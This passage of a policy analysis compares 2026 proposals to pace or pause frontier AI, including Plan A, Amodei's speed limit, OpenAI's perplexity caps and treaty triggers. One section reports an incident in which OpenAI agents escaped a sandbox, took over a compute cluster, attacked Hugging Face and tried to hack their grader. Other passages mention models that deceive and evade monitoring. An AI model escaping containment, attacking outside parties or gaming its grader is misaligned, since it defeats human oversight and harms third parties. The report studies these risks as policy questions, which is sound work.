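Plan A would require companies to publish all their AI research, whereas MIRI's draft would ban the publication of some AI research. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes this openness as central to the plan. Anyone could see roughly what an AI company's own researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. If one country disliked what another was doing, the two would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

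The AI Futures Project expects companies to spend less effort looking for new algorithms if they can't keep them secret. Governments would also steer companies towards improving their models with more compute, which is easier to see and limit. One reader doubted that openness would slow research, since Google had freely published the transformer. Another pointed out that nobody can take back a published discovery. If a new technique made freely available models dangerous, the governments would learn of it at the same time as everyone else.

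It's also unclear how a complaint would become a ban. One critic imagined an Indian company publishing a data set meant to make its model more pleasant to use. In this scenario, academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, though the usual benchmarks don't show it. They write to the American safety institute, which is already dealing with complaints about biased European models and a data center that harms fish. India's regulator, however, has approved the work.

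*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that an attempt at Plan A would fail to achieve its authors' goals, and cases like this suggest one way that could happen. Openness would let each government see what the other was doing, but if they disagreed about whether the work was dangerous, it would continue unless one of them threatened to leave the deal or attack.

### Plan S, Plan B and the rule that links them

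The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives. Plan S is a halt like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, and Plan B is what the United States would do if it couldn't reach a deal with China. Under Plans C and D, governments do less and the race goes on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a rule for choosing among the first three:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
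2. It tries very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S.
3. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens, it adopts Plan B. It resumes development as slowly as it can without losing to China, and tries to slow China down.

In one description of Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year, then uses that time to put the most capable AIs it can control to work on alignment. The government might also sabotage foreign projects that refuse to cooperate.

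Plan B is itself conditional, but the United States alone would decide whether the condition had been met. The rule sets no deadline for the talks and doesn't specify what would show that China was determined to race. US officials could therefore declare the talks a failure after a month or let them continue for years, depending on their own hopes for a deal.

The early pause also uses up time that Plan B may need. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, and talks took four months, Plan B would begin with a lead of only two months. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes calls for companies or countries to stop alone with no plan for a race that continues without them. If a global pause proved impossible, Alexander would have the leading safety-minded companies save their lead until just before superintelligence, when their models would be most useful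 for alignment research. Lifland has a fallback, but it would be much weaker after long, unsuccessful talks.

### The reply to Amodei

Lifland's post, published on 1 December 2026, answers an essay in which Dario Amodei rejected a pause but proposed a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Lifland takes the essay to imply that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so directly. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter, so an international deal is probably necessary.

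This argument depends on how long the safety work would take, which nobody knows. Lifland doesn't expect people to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in the next year or two, even with AI's help. Even if the work took only eighteen months, a United States with a six-month lead would still need China to slow down, or would have to accept falling behind.

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much better new model to improve later ones. Lifland supports the idea but thinks the period is too short. The AI Futures Project modeled the rule as if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Amodei promised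 to try would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

Thomas Larsen, another of Plan A's authors, told Axios that the development of superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Five months is about 4% of a decade. In the group's model, delaying an AI's main training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

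Lifland agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes about which ones qualify. Lifland would set the pace by limiting the compute companies use for research, rather than relying on those judgments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this could work. Each company would log its computing jobs and publish the totals by purpose. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They argue that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

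This method could be easier to use in a treaty than a finding that a model is safe, because inspectors can count chip-hours. They would still have to decide which research improves capabilities, and the same experiment can improve both safety and capabilities.

### Slowing down or stopping

Supporters of Plan A would rather slow AI than stop it, partly because they don't trust a long treaty to last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. An AI treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years but only a 21% chance of surviving thirty.

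A collapse would probably be more dangerous under Plan A than under a halt. If the deal failed in 2036, the rivals would resume racing with models as capable as the best human experts, whereas after a failed halt they would start with models much like today's, though perhaps with better algorithms. Plan A's supporters would reply that several years of work with capable models would also have improved alignment research. That helps only if safety has advanced enough to offset the more dangerous starting point.

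Defenders of a halt say it leaves the gradual approach available, because the body governing the halt could allow progressively larger models once researchers had credible evidence of safety. One defender described a halt as Plan A with two or three further steps, and saw little reason to argue about those steps before governments had begun the ones both plans share, such as tracking chips. Supporters of Plan A answer that MIRI's draft restricts the alignment research that would produce this evidence. They also think good containment is enough reason to let a model's developers continue, even before anyone has solved alignment.

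The defenders are right that stopping first preserves more choices. A government can raise a limit later, but it can't easily go back once models at the level of human geniuses exist, since somebody may have copied them. But secret research could continue during a halt. When one reader proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, such a project would be far behind the legal models. After a decade-long halt, it might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and have no legal competitor.

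That worry is a stronger argument against a thirty-year halt than against a halt of two or three years. The shorter halt would also give engineers time to finish the monitoring equipment. Beyond that, the choice depends largely on whether people can control AIs capable enough to solve alignment. Supporters of Plan A think this is plausible but aren't confident. Opponents expect any AI that could do the hardest safety work to be too dangerous to trust with it.

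### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A wins China's consent with concessions that Washington would probably refuse to make. Chinese companies would get access to American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

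Alexander thinks China would accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race, which partly confirms the problem. The story is meant to show China behaving realistically, but it assumes that American leaders make good decisions, so it gives little evidence about how a president would persuade Congress and the AI companies to give up their lead.

The plan offers them economic growth in return. In the story, AI makes the country so rich that by 2035 each person receives $1.6 million a year, adjusted for falling prices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Semafor reported that people who favor faster AI development had already criticized the plan and dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

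Cotra considers Plan A the most comprehensive account of how things could go well if superintelligence is near and alignment is very hard. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, released the day after Plan A, Larsen (2026) invited people to write competing plans in similar detail, because a plan's hidden problems are hard to find until someone has written it out that fully.

The two governments have so far agreed on much less. President Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping would "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) found little further detail in China's short record of their meeting.

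## The 2026 calls to pace automated AI research

*AI 2040* tells a story in which alarming advances push the US government into negotiations. The actual calls in 2026 to prepare for a slowdown came largely from people at the companies that would have to slow down. They worried mainly that AI would take over AI research. None of them drafted a treaty, and some of their proposals would need only a company's promise or a US law.

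### Anthropic's case for an option to pause

Anthropic published its evidence on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*. The company tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

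Claude was less reliable at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

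A treaty triggered by automated research would have to specify which part of the research has to be automated. By April, Claude might have passed a threshold for running experiments but still been well below one for choosing which ones to run.

Anthropic thought the most likely future was one in which AI does most of the research but people still set its direction. It was less sure about a later stage, when AI might build its successors alone. It wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development so that safety research and public institutions could keep up. A pause would be meaningful only if several well-funded developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and verified that the others had stopped. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's compliance, but conceded that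 such arrangements took decades to build.

The report combines an appeal for international coordination with the company's promise to join a verifiable slowdown. The promise is voluntary and depends on what rival developers do. The company did not propose a level of automation at which everyone should stop.

Some readers took the report as a stronger demand. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described it as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause, and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing is a fair reason to question the company's motives, but the company asked for the ability to pause and didn't ask anyone to use it yet.

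American policy was moving away from that kind of openness. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off access to its two newest frontier models for all foreign nationals, a group that would usually include international inspectors.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

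The 2026 calls did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and a government could do everything the 2026 statement asked without delaying any training run. The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, by contrast, asked laboratories to immediately stop training their most powerful models for at least six months.

The statement therefore has no trigger and creates no duty for companies. It calls for domestic and international preparation, which could lead to a conditional treaty if governments later agreed on when to use the tools. This probably made signing easier for people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown might be needed.

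akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the public list, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), including those of OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, called it the most important open letter in years (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

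Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman who supported the petition, soon went further than its signatories. In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic models had recently escaped their training environments and hacked real organizations, and that this showed a need for mandatory rules.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

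In the most serious of these incidents, in July, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, summarizes the incident in a report on automated AI research.

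Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes the agents' behavior in more detail. The agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack into the "grader", the system scoring their work.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group with greater abilities might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He bases this on personal judgment rather than a calculation.

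The incident would have activated a treaty trigger that required AI agents to escape containment and attack an outside organization, but not one that required serious financial losses, because the losses were small. The escape-and-attack trigger would give more warning, but minor cases would also activate it, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar but less complex incidents soon afterwards.

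### IFP's if-then version of pacing

IFP divided the employees' argument into three claims. It found empirical support for the first, that companies are getting close to fully automating AI research. The other two, that this would be dangerous and that building an option to pace the research is a good response, rest more on qualitative arguments.

Even the effect on the speed of progress was uncertain. Anthropic's tests suggested its Mythos models were improving faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's measurements in November gave stronger evidence of a speed-up.

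IFP considered "pacing" vague and proposed an if-then definition. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building applications, making models safer or helping society withstand their effects.

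Dean and Larsen also want companies to reallocate compute, but they would limit the share that goes to capabilities research. IFP's incentives are milder, and a company in a close race might decline them. IFP also says paced research could still advance much faster than research does now, as long as jumps as large as the one it attributes to Claude Mythos did not happen every day.

As proposed, this is a domestic policy. IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis and lists some questions that would have to be settled first, such as whether to limit all automated research above a certain speed or only certain kinds. Most of its 23 recommendations are also for American institutions, but the last two concern other countries:

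- **Recommendation 22** is for the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth, and to prepare ways to verify compliance.
- **Recommendation 23** is for countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on the technical capacity for verification.

Neither recommendation calls for a treaty or has a trigger. Together they would produce an agreed description of the danger and some means of checking what the other side is doing, both of which a conditional treaty needs. The dialogue with China is especially important because China is not a member of the institutes' network.

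Six other recommendations would support verification, including prizes for verification technology, a fully verifiable data center, and a consortium that the American institute, CAISI, would lead with industry. Intelligence agencies would also develop ways to monitor computing power unilaterally, which would give the United States some information even if talks with China failed. IFP wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year, but funding alone would not give the institute a permanent leader or earn Beijing's trust.

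IFP also recommends stricter controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to gain time and leverage. The United States could offer to relax those controls in exchange for inspections. But China might reasonably suspect that the guidelines, like the controls, were meant to preserve the American lead.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies would not have to take strictly in order.

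| Step | What would happen | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get ongoing access to a company, much like its employees | The company, though Amodei wants governments to require it |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with government help |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified | Governments |

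Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. The White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine a company's training process and finished models, report incidents, and check that the company was keeping its promises.

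Such evaluators could help with the main difficulty in enforcing ControlAI's proposed ban on AI improving AI, since they could see research that leaves no trace outside the company. But people from METR, which Amodei gives as an example, would mostly reassure Americans. For the third step, China would probably want inspectors of its own, or at least a say in choosing them.

The second step needs government help partly because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Only the third step could become a treaty, and Amodei describes it the most cautiously. In November he restated it as seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping American export controls.

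The plan has no trigger because Amodei thinks it is already time to slow down. He believes a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could do so little that studying them for signs of dangerous behavior was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

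### A speed limit in place of a pause

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier.

In the essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it would be undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is another conditional promise, but Anthropic alone would decide when the condition had been met.

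The chief executive's view that a pause is infeasible fits awkwardly with the June report, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected to join a verifiable one. The two positions are compatible if a pause is something to prepare for but not yet recommend. Still, a foreign government might wonder how hard Anthropic would work to make a pause possible, given his view.

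The speed limit is a 60-to-90-day wait before using a much better model to improve its successors. Each wait would start when such a model is completed and end automatically. The AI Futures Project thought the wait was too short.

A waiting period matters most if AI becomes very fast at building its successors, for example if a model needs 30 days to build a better one and each new model does all the work on the next.

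| Wait before using each new model | Generations in a year | Yearly gain if each generation is 50% better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | About 130 times |
| 14 days, as Amodei promised to try | 8 | About 26 times |
| 90 days | 3 | About 3.4 times |

In practice the limit would slow progress less than this, because a company could keep working with its older models during each wait. A company might also split one large improvement into several smaller ones, each too small to trigger the rule. To prevent this, a law could base the trigger on total progress since the last waiting period.

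The speed limit is a proposed domestic rule, and Anthropic's 14-day version is voluntary. Neither would apply to a Chinese company. Governments could copy the rule into a treaty, but inspectors would then have to find out which model had done which research, probably from company logs.

### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

Another idea was to limit how capable models become, rather than how they are built. In October, Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that such limits had become a main topic at The Curve, an annual Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders.

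Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted a version of the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that there should be changing limits on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

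The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

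That criticism seems a little harsh, because the second principle puts the burden of proof on developers, as Bengio and colleagues recommend. The first principle deserves more of the criticism. Nobody has a good measure of how smart a superintelligence is relative to people, and if AI tools counted as improving people's abilities, better AI could raise its own limit.

The proposal is for a voluntary agreement among companies. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

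### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), when he published OpenAI's scores.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. For each prediction, it gives every possible token a probability. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came next, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *n* tokens, then:

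loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

The loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). This means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

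He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Much like Finke's imagined compute cap, the limit would stay in place until a condition for relaxing it was met, but companies would adopt it and it would apply to the trained model.

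Perplexity has an important advantage over compute as a trigger, because a model's loss usually reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold at that level would not have covered them.

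### Comparing one company's score with another's

A common limit requires comparable scores, but companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models look better on a per-token measure (Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first model has a loss of 0.70 per token and the second has 0.56, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68.

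Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would mostly solve this problem. Developers would also have to agree on the test text, since a model trained mainly on code will predict code better than novels. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers comparison between companies one of the measure's two obvious weaknesses, but thinks tracking scores within each model family would still be useful.

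The other weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. In OpenAI's data, Mowshowitz found little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason at length. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among freely downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (plausible range 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially since a cap would give developers a reason to work harder on everything it didn't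 cover.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He offers to work on shared measures, and his aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

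The first concerns *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks such as coding and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan compares four OpenAI models using a combined capability score. The figures come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
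|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily manipulate the score. A company could adjust how it trains a model to make the loss worse without making the model less useful. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly. Keeping the test text secret wouldn't help much, because secrecy mainly stops developers from raising their scores, and this limit would give them a reason to lower them.

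Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks its models practice on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Companies could also look for better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance quickly when it rose.

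These objections are strong against a limit that uses only perplexity, but Pachocki had also proposed other measurements and had acknowledged that his measure leaves out later training. Larsen and colleagues similarly think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing AI, and that it could be part of a better system.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period. Like Pachocki, he is proposing standards for companies, with no treaty to enforce them. If governments used the measures in a treaty, inspectors with access to a model could calculate its loss themselves, but a model that can evade monitoring may also hide that ability from them. To estimate how much AI is speeding up research, inspectors would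 need a company's internal records and a credible guess at how fast its staff would have worked without AI.

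## The triggers and obligations compared, and tested against 2026

Most of the treaty proposals would impose their main obligation immediately, while most of the proposals for company commitments and American laws would impose theirs only after a triggering event.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides it is met | Obligation | Parties needed | Means of checking | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
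| Carnegie's if-then commitments | A dangerous capability | The developer | Add safeguards or stop | One company | The developer's tests | Possible escape clause if a rival gets close |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Developer, auditor or regulator, depending on the version | Similar models pause | Leading developers | Outside audits | Work meets a safety threshold |
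| Global compute cap | Training above 10²¹ FLOP, then above 10²⁴ | Fixed in the text; the parties can revise it | Safeguards, then a ban | Any two states | Reports on chips, whistleblowers | Evidence of safety; six months' notice |
| A Narrow Path | None for the bans; a compute threshold for licenses | National regulators | No superintelligence, no AI improving AI | Each country, then a treaty | Customer checks, chip controls | Knowing how to control superintelligence |
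| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A compute threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | A network of AI safety institutes | Audits, then a pause for that model | United States and China essential | Model tests, audits, chip tracking | Not specified |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | None | Governments, which must still define the lines | No prohibited uses or behaviors | Not specified | National regulators, an international body | None |
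| MIRI's draft agreement | None for the halt; worrying test results for extra pauses | A technical body under a US–China council | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | United States and China | Chip registers, inspectors, spy agencies | End of the catastrophic danger; 12 months' notice |
| Statement on Superintelligence | None | Nobody named | No superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
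| Plan A | A US–China agreement | The two governments | Stay under a shared capability limit | United States and China | Chip tracing, auditors, open research | Both raise the limit; proven alignment |
| If-then pacing | Risky automated research passes a threshold | US policymakers | Incentives to move compute and staff to other work | United States | Company disclosures, new verification tools | Not specified |
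| Amodei's speed limit | A developer completes a much better model | Not specified | Wait 60–90 days before using it to improve successors | United States | Embedded evaluators | Each wait ends automatically |
| OpenAI's limits | A capability limit, perhaps using perplexity | Not specified | Show adequate safeguards before passing it | Leading companies | Not specified | The limit loosens as safety improves |

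### How early each trigger warns, and who can check it

A compute threshold provides the earliest warning and is the easiest to check from outside, but developers can get around it with better algorithms, more training after pretraining, and more inference. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether to count only pretraining or the later stages too. A treaty that left this open would let each developer choose the smaller total.

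A capability trigger warns later, because testers need a model to test. Rewording a test can change the score considerably, which helps a developer that wants to stay under a limit. Tests can also saturate, meaning that they no longer distinguish between strong models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research by August. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, would first choose a result that would clearly persuade policymakers to pause development, then design the test around it. This would suit a treaty, because the parties would have agreed beforehand on what the result meant.

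Expert judgment can take account of dangers that no single test measures. METR's work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October is the closest thing so far to a treaty inspection. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, without payment from the company. Such a verdict depends on who picks the experts and what the company shows them. Outsiders may also have to take it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

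An acceleration trigger most closely matches what worries supporters of pacing, and could provide warning well before AI replaces a company's researchers. But it is the hardest to check, because a company can influence both the internal data and the baseline inspectors would have to rely on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. Such discretion might lead to sensible decisions inside a company, but a rival government couldn't rely on it.

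### Compute thresholds in autumn 2026

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so estimates are rough. One outside analyst guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimated that training gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered both gpt-oss-120B and Mythos, which exceeded it by a factor of a thousand. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ would have covered Mythos but not gpt-oss-120B. The revoked American order's level of 10²⁶ would have excluded most of the year's Claude models, judging by what Anthropic's chief architect disclosed.

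The lowest of these triggers would certainly have fired, but it would also have fired for GPT-4 in March 2023, so it does not show what changed in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

### Tested capability and the share of research that AI does

METR's *time horizon* expresses a model's ability as a number that a treaty could use. It is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

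A trigger set at eight hours, a working day, would therefore have fired already. If the trend continues, models will reach a horizon of *H* hours in 3.6 × log₂(*H*/27) months. They would reach a 40-hour working week in late January 2027 and a 167-hour working month in about September 2027. At one doubling every seven months, the rate in IFP's report, they would not reach the working month until about June 2028. Two governments using these two estimates could disagree by nine months about how long they had to prepare.

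The choice of tasks matters even more, because a trigger based on coding might have fired while one based on research judgment remained far off. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

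The invented treaty clause about a model that can do nine-tenths of an AI research team's work without help raises the same difficulty. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If "work" meant code, the clause would probably have been triggered. But the company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. By that measure, the clause was far from being triggered. The 26% figure rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so another government would want to repeat the estimate.

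The clause might be triggered soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The volume of code is a poor guide to the speed of research. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Discussing an earlier, eightfold figure, Thomas Kwa of METR and his readers considered the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work took half of a researcher's time before AI, even instant coding could only double total output. The 45-fold rise must therefore mean that other work is not a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code adds little, but neither explanation shows how much faster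 research is going.

### What outside experts concluded

An expert panel that could act only after finding an unacceptable risk probably would not have stopped Anthropic over automated research in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low.

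Earlier in the year, Anthropic might have failed the stricter of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty's two tests, which puts the burden of proof on developers. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized the size and framing of a staff survey, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also says that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR did not say that the risk was high, but under the stricter test, the company's failure to make its case could be enough for a pause.

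### Whether AI progress had doubled

Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automation. Some of the available estimates are above that threshold and others are below it.

| Evidence | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
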